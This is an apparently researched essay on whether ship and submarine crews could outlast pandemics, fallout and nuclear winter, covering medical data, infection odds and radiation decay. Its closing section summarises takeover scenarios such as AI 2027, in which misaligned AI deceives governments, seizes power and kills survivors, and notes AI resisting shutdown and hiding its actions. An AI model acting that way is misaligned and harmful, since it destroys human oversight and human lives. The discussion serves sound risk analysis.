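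An officer on a cargo ship can get free medical advice from doctors ashore by radio or satellite. *The Epidemiology of Maritime Patients Requiring Medical Evacuation* (Dillard, Maynard and Kashyap, 2023) reviews 16 studies of such calls and of evacuations. One Italian center received 27,473 calls in ten years, 13.5% of them critical. A Singapore hospital that took 2,320 calls over 21 years recorded an evacuation in 12% of cases, a change of course in 27% and help at the next port in 38%, with some overlap. Many of those patients would have had no further treatment on a ship that could not reach land.

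### Serious cases in a year without a port

Submarine patrol reports can show how often a crew falls seriously ill, unlike records of calls to doctors ashore, which don't give the number of healthy people aboard. A crew of 140 adds up to 51,100 person-days in a year, and multiplying that by the rate in each study gives the expected number of cases.

Tansey, Wilson and Schaefer (1979), in *Analysis of health data from 10 years of Polaris submarine patrols*, used the medical reports from 885 patrols by American ballistic-missile submarines between 1963 and 1973. They assumed 140 men and 60 days per patrol. They counted only cases that kept a man from work for at least a day, and left out men who died or transferred to another vessel. In 1968–73, after the navy had improved the air purifiers, there were 0.184 cases per 1,000 person-days:

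$$\frac{0.184}{1{,}000}\times 51{,}100 \approx 9.4 \text{ cases a year.}$$

Scutt and O'Shea reviewed 13 years of reports from Vanguard-class boats, which carried about 150 men for about three months at a time. About one patrol in three had a medical case that threatened to end it, and one in 15 had an evacuation. The boats' junior doctors managed 79% of those patrol-threatening cases aboard.

The table adds older studies that Prucka, Shelhamer and Cordero (2026) collect in *Submarine medicine as an analog for spaceflight*.

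| Kind of case | Patrols studied | Expected in a year, crew of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept someone from work for at least a day | 525 American missile patrols, 1968–73 | 9 |
| Surgical problem | 100 British and 360 American missile patrols | 6–7 |
| Threatened to end the patrol | Vanguard-class patrols over 13 years | 1.3 |
| Evacuation from a ballistic-missile submarine | All of the above | 0.06–0.3 |
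| Evacuation from any American submarine | 1993–96 | 3–4 |
| Death | 360 American missile patrols, 1963–67 | 0.07 |

About one case a year would need a hospital. The surgical problems in the second row include back pain and minor injuries. Of the 106 British patients in that row, the navy evacuated one and sent 12 to a hospital after the patrol, or 0.8 a year for a crew of 140. This rate is close to the 1.3 a year from the Vanguard-class reports.

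The two evacuation rates differ by a factor of ten or more. American submarines in the 1990s had no doctor, and many were attack submarines, which lose less by surfacing than a boat on deterrent patrol. Evacuation rates therefore depend on how willing a captain is to send someone ashore as well as on how ill the crew is. The American rate has not fallen since the 1990s. *Reduced physical activity during submarine deployment* (Kirk, Mavropalias and colleagues, 2026) cites 1,283 evacuations from American submarines between 2012 and 2020, or 143 a year. If 19 to 26 American boats are at sea at a time, as estimated earlier, that is five to eight evacuations for each year a boat spends at sea.

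Most of those patients were not dying, so the missile patrols are a better guide to deaths. The four deaths in the 1960s resulted from an explosion, a suicide, an inflamed heart and a brain tumor. If every evacuated patient would have died without a hospital, adding the highest evacuation rate for ballistic-missile submarines to the death rate gives 0.37 deaths a year. The chance of getting through a year without a death would then be $e^{-0.37}$, or 69%. If all the evacuated patients would have lived, the chance would be 93%.

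Less serious complaints would be much more common. Thomas, Hooper and colleagues analyzed 136 patrols in *A method for monitoring the health of U.S. Navy submarine crewmembers* (2000) and expected one or two events that might affect the mission per ten people in 100 days. At that rate, a crew of 140 would have between 50 and 100 such events a year. *Accidents and injuries among U.S. Navy crewmembers during extended submarine patrols* (2001) implies 20 to 26 accidents a year, each with about two days of light duty or none. Bohnker, Sherman and McGinnis recorded 4.38 medical visits per 100 person-weeks in the American fleet in the Middle East in *Disease and nonbattle injury patterns* (2003), which would mean about 320 visits a year for a crew of 140.

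Submariners tend to be healthier than other crews because navies screen them before they sail. Tansey and colleagues found more than twice as many illnesses per person-day on destroyers and similar ships in 1973 as on submarines. Respiratory illness made up about 40% of the difference, and most of the rest came from injuries, stomach and bowel illness, and other infections. At the submariners' rate of serious illness, a cargo crew of 20 would have a case needing a hospital about once every six to nine years. The true rate is probably higher, since merchant crews include older people and get less screening.

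Cruise passengers are older still. One study in Dillard and colleagues' review found that a ship's doctor could expect four life-threatening cases per voyage, at least one of which would need urgent transport ashore. Without access to a port, some people on a cruise ship would probably die within weeks.

### Appendicitis, teeth and daily medicines

Appendicitis caused four of the 14 evacuations in the 1960s American study. Corpsmen now treat it with antibiotics, which fail in about 15% of submariners, a figure that covers patients who later reached a surgeon. Prucka and colleagues report that the treatment fails within a year in about 30% of patients in the general population, because the infection can return.

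The British doctors diagnosed about 20 cases of appendicitis in 100 patrols, or 1.2 a year for a crew of 140. Some of these were probably other kinds of stomach pain, because only one or two young adults in 1,000 get appendicitis each year. If the true rate is 1.5 per 1,000 and antibiotics fail in 30% of cases, a crew of 140 would have a case they could not cure about once in 16 years, or once in three years at the British rate of diagnosis.

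Surgery would then be the patient's best chance. In 1942 a medic on the American submarine USS Seadragon removed a shipmate's appendix with the help of bent kitchen spoons, and the patient recovered. Prucka and colleagues would prefer to train people in advance. They cite a NASA working group that thought a doctor who wasn't a surgeon could learn a few important operations in six months. They also cite an estimate that a surface ship with an operating room could have handled 63% of the cases evacuated from submarines. A submarine that met an aircraft carrier might therefore get most of the care its crew needed, but the meeting could bring an infection aboard.

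Dental emergencies are more frequent but rarely fatal. Beardslee and colleagues mention 109 emergency dental visits during 240 submarine patrols. If a patrol lasts 70 days, that is two or three visits per year at sea. Crew members have had teeth filled and pulled underwater, and in 1970 someone on a British submarine repaired a broken tooth with car-body resin. In one crew, the share of men who brushed their teeth less than once a day rose from 2.5% on land to more than 20% at sea.

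Daily medicines would run out for good. Before American navy doctors approve a submariner with a lasting illness, they ask whether treatment can continue at sea, so few submariners should depend on a drug to stay alive. Some submariners still have chronic conditions. Kirk and colleagues cite records of 26,014 Americans in their last year of active service, of whom 7.6% had high blood pressure. At that rate, a crew of 140 would include about 11 people with the condition. Most could live for years without treatment, but their risk of a stroke or heart attack would grow. On a cruise ship, a passenger with type 1 diabetes would die within days or weeks of the last insulin dose.

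### The effects of months at sea

Psychiatric problems led to 24% of evacuations from American submarines between 2012 and 2020, and half of those patients were suicidal. Sailors aged 21 to 25 made up 52% of the psychiatric patients but 38% of the medical ones. A corpsman can give drugs and have someone watch the patient, but neither is easy to keep up for months in a crowded submarine.

Older patrol data look more reassuring. Tansey and colleagues found 0.012 neuropsychiatric cases per 1,000 person-days, or about 0.6 cases a year for a crew of 140. They also cite a study of 554 patrols in which such cases were no more common at sea than during the preceding weeks of preparation. Both studies counted problems during patrols of about two months, so they would have missed any that appeared later.

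Personal accounts suggest that longer patrols are harder. A former submariner writing for BASIC, a British think tank on nuclear policy, heard that errors, arguments and disciplinary problems became more common after about 50 days on one unusually long patrol. Former chef Zane Utley told Forces News that some people on a 217-day patrol would have spent the whole time within about 30 meters, and he expects serious mental health problems among them in a few years.

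In a well-known description, isolated crews go through three stages: anxiety at the start, boredom and depression in the middle, and jittery excitement near the end. Prucka and colleagues report that a long study on the International Space Station did not find this pattern. After a global catastrophe, a crew would have no end date to look forward to, and many of its members would believe that their families were dead. No crew on patrol has had to cope with that while running a reactor.

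Lack of exercise and sunlight weakens the body more predictably. Kirk and colleagues describe a survey of 21 Australian submariners whose weekly physical activity fell from 745 minutes on land to 118 at sea. On a Dutch submarine, ten men lost an average of 4.1 kg of muscle and other lean tissue in three months. Larger submarines may weaken the body less. Among 53 men on a 92-day patrol aboard an American missile submarine, the obese men lost fat without losing muscle, and nobody's bones weakened.

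Vitamin D levels fell by 15% to 47% during the patrols that Prucka and colleagues reviewed. The drop did no measurable damage to bone over three months, but a year without sunlight or supplements could weaken it. A crew could prevent the deficiency by spending time on deck, if surfacing was safe. Weakness would matter most on arrival, when people who had barely walked for months would have to carry supplies, build shelters and farm.

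### How well isolation keeps a disease out

A vessel that left port before a disease began to spread there is safe until it meets someone. If voyages last $L$ days and departures are evenly spread, the share of vessels that have been out for more than $t$ days is

$$1-\frac{t}{L}$$

as long as $t$ is less than $L$. Here $t$ is the number of days that the disease has been spreading in ports when the world notices it.

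| Length of voyage | Spreading for 10 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days | 67% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 days | 87% | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| 200 days | 95% | 85% | 70% | 55% |

Long patrols give the most protection. If 12 ballistic-missile submarines are on 75-day patrols and a disease has spread unnoticed for 60 days, the chance that at least one of them left before it began spreading is $1-0.8^{12}$, or 93%. If the disease has spread unnoticed for 75 days, the chance is zero, unless some boats are on much longer patrols, as British ones have been.

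A vessel that left later may still have nobody infected aboard. If a share $p$ of people carry the disease and $n$ of them board, the chance that none of them has it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Small crews are much more likely to sail free of infection. If 1% of people are infected when a vessel leaves port, the chance that nobody aboard is infected is 82% for a cargo crew of 20, 24% for a submarine crew of 140, and less than one in a trillion for 3,000 people on a cruise ship. If every large cargo ship now at sea had sailed at that infection rate, about 37,000 of 45,000 would carry no infection, compared with about eight of the 33 nuclear submarines.

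The formula assumes that everyone has the same, independent risk of infection, that nobody tests or quarantines the crew, and that nobody joins later. In practice, infections cluster among people who live and work together, so the same total number of infections would leave more crews uninfected and give the others more cases. A test that caught 80% of infected people would cut the share boarding with the disease from 1% to 0.2% and raise a submarine's chance of sailing with nobody infected from 24% to 76%.

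Isolation loses most of its protective value if people spread a disease for a long time before they have symptoms. Suppose infections double every five days and doctors notice the disease when 1% of the population is infected. A submarine that left 20 days before that, when 0.06% were infected, has a 92% chance of having no one infected aboard. If doctors notice only when 30% are infected, about 2% were infected 20 days before, and the chance falls to 7%. A submarine that left 40 days before detection would have an 85% chance.

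A crew would also have trouble knowing whether anyone aboard was infected. Two weeks without symptoms would suggest that the crew was free of influenza, but would not rule out a disease that causes no symptoms for two months. A person or AI trying to kill everyone would have reason to choose such a pathogen.

### What happened when infections got aboard

Colds on submarines usually die out at sea. Crews catch them from local people while preparing for a patrol, and the infections stop spreading when too few of the crew can still catch them. In two crews that researchers followed in the early 1970s, 43% and 27% had a respiratory infection, nearly all before departure. But Tansey and colleagues describe two outbreaks that began in the third or fourth week of a patrol. One was a lung infection on a nuclear submarine, caused by *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium with a long incubation period.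 In the other, researchers suspected that a virus already in someone's body had become active again.

In 1918, influenza spread much further on a crowded ship, the New Zealand troopship Tahiti. The troops had to stay aboard when it stopped at Freetown in West Africa, but officers went to a meeting on an infected warship and local workers loaded coal. About nine-tenths of the 1,217 people aboard fell ill, and 77 died.

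Several outbreaks of COVID-19 had similarly high attack rates, meaning the share of people aboard who became infected:

| Vessel | People aboard | Attack rate | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Theodore Roosevelt, 2020 | 4,985 | At least 22% | Port call or arriving flights |
| Charles de Gaulle, 2020 | 1,767 | 65% | Arriving flights, then perhaps a port call |
| American fishing vessel, 2020 | 122 | Over 85% | Infected before departure |
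| South Korean landing ship | 85 | 45% | Unclear |

The American aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt had its first known cases of COVID-19 about two weeks after a port call in Vietnam. *Systematic Review on Outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2 on Cruise, Navy and Cargo Ships* reports that 1,102 people tested positive within five weeks, although the navy had moved most of the crew ashore in Guam. The real number was probably higher. *SARS-CoV-2 Infections and Serologic Responses* (Payne, Smith-Jeffcoat and colleagues, 2020) found antibodies in about 60% of 382 crew members, though these were volunteers and may not have been typical. One sailor died, and *U.S. Navy’s Response to a Shipboard Coronavirus Outbreak* says more could have died without the hospital on Guam, because the outbreak would quickly have exhausted the ship's own medical resources.

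*Investigation of a COVID-19 outbreak on the Charles de Gaulle aircraft carrier* counted 1,148 cases on the French ship, where half the crew members studied were under 30. French officials concluded that the virus was probably aboard before the ship called at Brest in March, brought by people flown out to the carrier. The smallest warship in the table had 38 cases. *Analysis of the on-ship transmission of the COVID-19 mass outbreak* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) traced their spread from one deck to others.

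The outbreak on the fishing vessel shows that testing before departure can fail to keep a virus off a ship. *Neutralizing antibodies correlate with protection from SARS-CoV-2 in humans* (Addetia, Crawford and colleagues, 2020) reports virus and antibody test results from before departure for 120 of the 122 people aboard. Someone was probably carrying too little virus for the test to detect. Only three people had sailed with antibodies able to block the virus, and none of them caught it.

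New arrivals can also infect a crew that is already at sea. On a cruise ship at Nagasaki in 2020, the first crew members with fevers were entertainers who had come from Europe and boarded a few days before, according to *Epidemiology of Coronavirus Disease Outbreak among Crewmembers on Cruise Ship*. About a third of the crew later had a raised temperature. COVID-19 also reached the Dutch submarine Dolfijn, which returned home ahead of schedule in March 2020 after eight of its 58 crew members tested positive.

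If a disease had these attack rates and killed everyone it infected, a submarine crew of 140 would be reduced to 49 people at a rate of 65%, or 21 at a rate of 85%. Even the 49 might include too few reactor operators to run the boat, and at the 65% rate there would be a 65% chance that the only medic was dead.

Other submarines were on patrol when COVID-19 began and missed its arrival at their home ports. China reported the first cases on December 31, 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic 71 days later. Only about 5% of submarines on 75-day patrols would have been at sea for that whole period. Many more had left before the virus was common near their bases, so most crews were probably uninfected. Navies sometimes keep bad news from crews on patrol, so some submariners may have learned of the pandemic only on their way home.

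### Coming back

Every crew that stayed healthy in 2020 returned to a world where the virus was still spreading. The WHO's COVID-19 emergency lasted more than three years, and the main waves of the 1918 influenza lasted about a year. A submarine's food would run out long before a pandemic of either length ended, so its crew would have to land or find supplies.

People who have avoided a disease have no immunity to it. Beckstead notes that isolated peoples are vulnerable to illnesses that most others resist, and a returning crew would be similarly vulnerable to the new disease. Survivors on land might have recovered and become immune, but some could still pass the disease on. Meeting them could be as dangerous for the crew as the first wave was for everyone else.

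A vaccine would help only if one existed and could be delivered, and even then it might not be enough. *Outbreak of COVID-19 Among a Highly Vaccinated Population* (Servies, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a July 2021 outbreak on an American warship with about 350 people aboard, over 98% of them vaccinated. The outbreak followed a port visit to Iceland, where only vaccinated people had been allowed ashore. The first patient tested positive six days after the ship left.

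Even a careful landing would carry a large risk if the disease was still present. If each person ashore had a 1% chance of infection per day and ten people spent 30 days looking for food, the chance that none of them would catch the disease would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The crew could send fewer people, choose an uninhabited island, or take food from an empty warehouse instead of from other survivors. It could also make the landing party live apart until the incubation period had passed, though a submarine has no separate ventilation for a sick ward. If the disease caused no symptoms for 60 days, that quarantine would use up most of the crew's remaining food.

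Supplies from another ship carry less risk if they come without people. A crew could leave sealed food on deck for a few days, wash the packages, or take grain from a ship whose crew had been at sea longer than the incubation period. Two uninfected crews could also join without endangering each other, but neither could be sure the other was uninfected.

A disease that killed everyone it infected might leave the coast safer than a milder one. Many viruses would disappear within weeks without living hosts, so a crew that landed after the last patient had died might never be exposed. But the pathogen could survive in animals, as plague does, or in soil, as anthrax spores can for decades. With no laboratory to test for it, the crew could find out only by sending people ashore and seeing whether they fell ill.

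## Waiting out fallout and years of reduced sunlight

A crew can check for radiation much more easily than for a disease. A nuclear submarine carries radiation meters because it runs a reactor, so its crew could approach a coast, take readings and leave if the radiation was too high. Fallout also fades quickly enough for a submarine to wait out the worst of it. But the cold and dark that could follow a nuclear war would last for years, far longer than the submarine's food.

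### How fast fallout fades

Fallout is the radioactive dust that comes down after a nuclear explosion. It is heaviest when a weapon explodes close to the ground and draws up soil and wreckage. The dust contains many radioactive substances, and the shortest-lived ones disappear first, so the dose rate drops steeply in the first days and more slowly afterwards. If $R_1$ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion, the rate after $t$ hours is roughly

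$$R(t)=R_1\,t^{-1.2}.$$

The dose rate from fallout drops about tenfold each time the fallout's age increases sevenfold. After 90 days (2,160 hours), the rate is about a ten-thousandth of $R_1$, the rate one hour after detonation.

The table applies the rule to a very contaminated place, where people in the open would receive 10 grays per hour one hour after the explosion. The gray (Gy) is a unit of absorbed radiation, and about 4 Gy within a few days kills roughly half of untreated people.

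| Time of landing after the explosion | Dose rate compared with the first hour | Dose from the next 30 days outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1/45 | 13 Gy |
| 14 days | 1/1,100 | 3.2 Gy |
| 30 days | 1/2,700 | 1.7 Gy |
| 90 days | 1/10,000 | 0.6 Gy |
| 180 days | 1/23,000 | 0.3 Gy |

A crew that landed after 90 days would probably survive even there, but it shouldn't settle. A year outdoors would give each person a dose of about 3 Gy, enough to raise the risk of cancer considerably, although the rule overstates doses after the first six months. Most coasts would have far less fallout, and the crew could use its radiation meters to find one.

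The rule does not work for cobalt bombs. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.26 years, so 97% of its radiation would remain after 90 days and about half after five years. Turchin and Green also worry that wartime attacks on nuclear power stations could release cesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. A submarine crew could not wait at sea for either isotope to decay and would have to find land that the contamination had missed.

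### What water stops

About 60 cm of water stops 90% of the gamma rays from fallout, so 3 meters weakens them by a factor of 100,000. A submarine 50 meters down is safe from fallout on the surface, but a diesel-electric one could draw in fallout with the air it needs.

Water does not protect submarines from blast, because it carries pressure waves well. A submarine can withstand some nearby explosions, but a close enough one would break the hull. Radioactive material in the sea could also enter the desalination plant's intake pipes, although distillation removes most of it.

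A surface ship has no water above it, so fallout collects on its decks. Fallout that lands in the surrounding sea sinks and mixes with the water instead of staying on the surface as it does on land. Most of the crew's dose therefore comes from fallout on the ship itself, and hosing the ship down early can prevent much of the harm. Many warships have sprinklers for this purpose and can close off their ventilation.

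### The Lucky Dragon No. 5

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The Japanese tuna boat Lucky Dragon No. 5 was 160 km to the east, outside the announced danger zone. A few hours after the flash, white ash made of pulverized coral began to fall on the boat. It fell for about four and a half hours and lay thick enough on the deck to show footprints. The 23 men didn't know what it was, and they spent almost six hours hauling in their lines and dealing with the catch before starting the two-week trip home.

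All 23 men developed acute radiation sickness. *Management Considerations for Tooth Extraction in a 70-Year-Old Survivor*, a medical report about one of them, gives estimated doses of 1.7 to 6.9 Gy. Vomiting and diarrhea came first, then blisters after three days and hair loss after a week. One man died of organ failure on day 207, and the other 22 eventually left the hospital.

The men's blood counts fell between the fourth and seventh weeks, after they had reached the hospital. Low counts raise the risk of infection and bleeding. A crew without a port would have had only the medical supplies on board during those weeks.

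The decay rule gives a rough estimate of how much radiation the men could have avoided. If all the ash had landed within eight hours of the explosion and none had washed off, 63% of their dose from the deck during the voyage would have come after the first day. The crew did wash the boat on the way home, but ash had also got into the cabins and the men's hair, noses and ears. A crew that recognized fallout could go below while it fell, then wash the ship and throw away contaminated clothes.

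### How long the sunlight would be reduced

Burning cities could send smoke into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the clouds. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that no rain falls there to wash the smoke out. The smoke therefore spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which carries the soot higher.

*Marine wild-capture fisheries after nuclear war* (Scherrer, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) compares six simulated wars with past volcanic eruptions. The table gives the average fall in sea surface temperature in the worst year for three of the wars and three eruptions.

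| Event | Soot reaching the upper atmosphere | Fall in sea surface temperature | Time the particles stay aloft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinatubo eruption, 1991 | – | About 0.1 °C | About 2 years |
| Tambora eruption, 1815 | – | About 1 °C | About 2 years |
| Samalas eruption, 1257 | – | 1–2 °C | About 2 years |
| India–Pakistan war, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 0.5 °C | About 10 years |
| India–Pakistan war, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 3.5 °C | About 10 years |
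| US–Russia war, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 6.4 °C | About 10 years |

Land cools much faster than water. In the US–Russia simulation, the Earth cools by an average of 7 °C within months, but the sea surface is coldest three to four years after the war, according to Nautilus' *What Nuclear War Means for the Ocean*. An asteroid impact could fill the air with both dust and soot from fires. In simulations of the impact that killed the dinosaurs, it is generally too dark for plants to grow for one to two years, and the cold lasts more than a decade, though a smaller asteroid would have less effect.

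The effects of nuclear war on the climate are still disputed (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, one research team expects fires to produce and spread much less soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, found large uncertainties at every step from the choice of targets to the failure of crops. Its largest proposed baseline scenario involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number behind the estimate of 150 million tonnes of soot.

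For a crew at sea, how high the smoke rises matters more than how much of it there is. Smoke that stays in the lower atmosphere washes out within weeks, and a submarine could easily wait that long. But in simulations by Scherrer and colleagues, even 5 million tonnes in the upper atmosphere takes about ten years to clear. A smaller war would make those years milder but not much shorter.

### Frozen ports and smaller catches

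Harrison, Rohr and colleagues (2022) found in *A New Ocean State After Nuclear War* that after the largest war they studied, the sea surface would take decades to recover and changes to Arctic sea ice would probably last for thousands of years. Ice would block the harbors of Tianjin, Copenhagen and St. Petersburg, according to *How nuclear war would affect Earth today* (2022), a Louisiana State University press release. Three years after the war, the Baltic would be frozen all year round.

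Accounts of the study disagree on how far the ice would spread. The press release gives an increase of more than 6 million square miles (about 16 million square kilometers), while Rutgers' *Nuclear War Would Rewire the Physical, Biological and Ecological States of Oceans* gives 10 million square kilometers. Snider (2022), in *New study focuses on the impact of nuclear war on the oceans*, puts the southern limit in the Pacific at Shanghai but also lists ice in the South China Sea, which is much farther south. All of these figures come from one climate model, and the National Academies consider reliance on a single model a weakness of the research on oceans.

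A submarine could travel under the ice, as Turchin and Green point out, but its crew would eventually have to reach open water or land. An ordinary cargo ship could not reach an ice-bound port. Waters in the tropics and much of the Southern Hemisphere would stay free of ice.

Fishing would suffer less than farming because fish can move to better waters and the sea cools less than the land. Scherrer and colleagues expect that if people kept fishing as they do now, the world's catch would fall by up to 31% in the third year after a US–Russia war and recover in about 14 years. Catches would rise in some subtropical waters, especially in the Atlantic. Past nuclear accidents contaminated fish badly near the site but not across whole oceans, so fish caught far from the war might be safer than food grown on land.

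In the later study, the growth of ocean plants would fall by more than 50%, compared with 37% in the earlier work, according to Gruber (2022), an editor at the journal that published it. The larger figure may describe the worst months and the smaller one the worst full year, since Nautilus reports that plankton would fall by half within months and then remain at least 20% below normal for years. Fish stocks would fall by about 20% in the first decade, close to the earlier estimate. According to the university's press release, the changes would "halt most fishing". A 20% drop in fish would not do that by itself, but ice or a lack of fuel might.

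Overfishing could damage fish stocks more than the cold. Scherrer and colleagues found that stocks could fall by about 84% if high prices caused a rush to fish. Fish could not replace the lost crops. The world produces about 25 times as much cereal as fish by weight, and cereal has almost six times as many calories per gram. A 30% larger catch would add calories equal to only about 0.2% of the cereal harvest, while even the smallest war in the table would cut crop production by 11% for five years.

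The crews of all the world's larger fishing vessels could feed themselves on about 330,000 tonnes of fish a year, less than half a percent of the reduced catch. The crew of 13 in the earlier example had enough fuel to fish for 500 days. Catching each fish may take more fuel as stocks shrink. If so, a 24% fall in stocks, the largest that Scherrer and colleagues found without extra fishing, would cut the 500 days to about 475, and an 84% fall would cut them to 280.

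### Landing in a hungry world

The ballistic-missile submarine in the earlier example has an average of 52.5 days of food left when the catastrophe begins, or 87.5 days on 60% rations. By the time the food ran out, fallout radiation would have dropped to between a five-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its first-hour level. Ten years of reduced sunlight would last about 42 times as long as the food, even on short rations. The crew would have to go ashore during the first failed harvests, when people on land were eating what remained in stores and barns.

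Even a submarine crew with enough food for 217 days, the length of the record British patrol, would run out while the sea was still getting colder. A converted submarine with five years of food could stay at sea through the coldest years, but no navy has one. A bulk carrier carrying grain might have enough food for the whole decade, if the crew could keep the grain dry and the ship afloat.

When sunlight returned, more ultraviolet light would get through, because smoke and nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, using simulations of the 10 to 15 years after a war. People who had to farm or fish outdoors would be especially exposed.

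### How a crew would learn what had happened

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. The strength of a signal falls to 37% over a distance called the skin depth, which in seawater is roughly

$$\delta \approx \frac{503}{\sqrt{4f}}\ \text{meters},$$

where $f$ is the frequency in hertz and 4 is the usual conductivity of seawater in siemens per meter. At 300 megahertz, a frequency that some military satellites use, the skin depth is about 1.5 cm, and a submarine has to raise an antenna above the surface. At 20 kilohertz, it is 1.8 meters. Navies therefore send orders by very-low-frequency radio, which a submarine can pick up with a long wire or a buoy that it tows just below the surface. The signal is slow and carries short text messages. The crew can listen without giving away its position, but it can't reply this way.

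The very-low-frequency transmitters used to reach submarines are obvious targets because they are few and need enormous antennas. Some countries have aircraft that can take over by trailing a wire several kilometers long, but these need fuel and a runway. A submarine crew's first sign of a war might be an order or the loss of the signal. If the signal stopped, the crew would have to rule out a fault in its own receiver before assuming that a war had begun.

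Each new British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government and killed everyone entitled to order a nuclear strike. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office, so nobody has published one. The reported options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to let the commander decide, or to put the submarine under the command of an ally, usually given as the United States or Australia. The historian Peter Hennessy has said that one of the commander's checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

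The letters deal with the use of the missiles. Only one of the reported options, joining an ally, would give the crew somewhere to go. The crew would have to gather all other information itself. Baum and colleagues include monitoring of the outside world among the qualities of a good refuge, because the people inside have to decide when to leave. A submarine crew could use sonar to detect whether merchant ships were still moving. With an antenna up, it could search for broadcasters, amateur radio operators and other ships.

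Turchin and Green propose that the crew first work out what kind of catastrophe has happened and how large it is, then take samples at the surface and send short expeditions ashore before choosing a place to settle. They want refuge submarines to carry protective suits, air filters and drones for this. An ordinary submarine has some radiation equipment but little for exploring a coast. Its crew would also have to complete these steps within the 50 to 90 days before the food ran out.

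### Losing the home port

The port a submarine left might no longer exist. An enemy has good reason to attack naval bases, because about 120 of the world's nuclear submarines are in port on an average day, and they are much easier to destroy there than at sea. The United States keeps its ballistic-missile submarines at two bases, and Britain and France keep theirs at one each. Large commercial ports are likely targets too, because armies need them to move troops and fuel.

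A naval base might be one of the worst places to land, because attackers who wanted to wreck its docks and bunkers might explode weapons at ground level, which produces the most fallout. A nuclear submarine could go elsewhere. At 10 knots it covers 240 nautical miles a day, or 12,000 in 50 days, enough to reach almost any coast in the world.

Finding a suitable harbor would be harder. Turchin and Green want the submarine to dock and supply a new settlement with electricity, but an Ohio-class boat needs about 11 meters of water on the surface. Many harbors that deep are large ports or naval bases. At a small fishing port, the crew would have to anchor offshore and ferry people and equipment ashore.

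### Survivors on land

Beckstead argues that nuclear wars, large eruptions and asteroid impacts would leave many people alive on land, at least at first. He cites a 1979 US government estimate that an all-out war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of people in Russia within 30 days. Even if 77% of today's Americans died, nearly 80 million would be left. Famine would probably kill more people than the explosions. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate of more than 5 billion deaths after a war between the United States and Russia, which could leave up to about 3 billion people alive. The 4,200 people on nuclear submarines would then be about one in 700,000 of the survivors.

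Beckstead reports that Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population, with 4.5 months of food. That food would last longer than the average submarine could hold out, and the bunkers would shelter about 1,800 times as many people as there are on nuclear submarines at sea. However, the Swiss would need enough warning to get inside.

Food stocks on land are also far larger than those at sea. Beckstead notes that food would remain in grain stores, shops and livestock. A hidden refuge might escape the fighting over this food, but a small armed group could also survive by seizing and defending a grain elevator, which would hold much more food than a submarine.

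Turchin and Green reply that survival depends on more than the number of survivors. Survivors on land could be scattered, injured and unprepared, and even thousands of them might die out. A submarine crew would arrive with leaders, technical skills and a working reactor, and could bring other survivors together. They call such crews possible "centers of crystallization" for a new civilization.

The argument that a submarine crew could help organize survivors is strongest for a catastrophe that leaves only small, isolated groups. After the simulated nuclear wars, at least hundreds of millions of people would still be alive, including soldiers, engineers and local officials who already know the area. These survivors would have less need of a submarine crew to organize them, and might see 140 hungry strangers as a burden.

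The crew could offer electricity to people ashore. The American aircraft carrier USS Lexington supplied power to Tacoma, Washington, for about a month in the winter of 1929–30. If a submarine could send 5 megawatts ashore, it could run water pumps, a hospital and cold stores for fish. It could replace only a little of the missing sunlight. If lamps and crops turned 1% of the electricity into food energy, growing enough for one person would take about 12 kilowatts, so 5 megawatts would feed about 400 people. The crew would also need grow lamps, seeds and a building for the crops, none of which submarines carry.

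## Whether an AI-directed attack would reach crews at sea

A misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, could search for ships it had missed, change its methods when one failed, and wait. Disease and fallout can't do this, and fallout fades whether or not anyone survives it. Isolation can keep a crew free of infection, but a crew hiding from an AI that keeps searching has to avoid detection every day.

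An attack of this kind would depend on future AI systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

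### What writers on AI expect for the last survivors

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, an AI-directed attack kills submarine crews. Misaligned American and Chinese AI systems agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which deceives both countries. It delays its attack for an unusually long time because gathering more power first makes success more certain. By early 2030 its robot economy fills large parts of the ocean. Later that year it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines".

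The scenario doesn't explain how the drones find the submarines. By then, AI systems have been working inside both countries' armed forces for about two years, so they might already have the submarines' locations or be able to order them home. Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe the story as one of many possible futures, and in their other ending humans stay in control.

Beckstead classes runaway AI as overkill because such a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. Turchin and Green agree about superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, but they think submarines could outlast a more limited attack. They imagine a military computer virus with elements of AI that turns cars, home robots and drones against people. The machines would stop when they ran out of energy and nobody was making new ones. Until then, submarines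 could hide in deep, remote water, and they spend much of their time cut off from the networks that would carry the virus.

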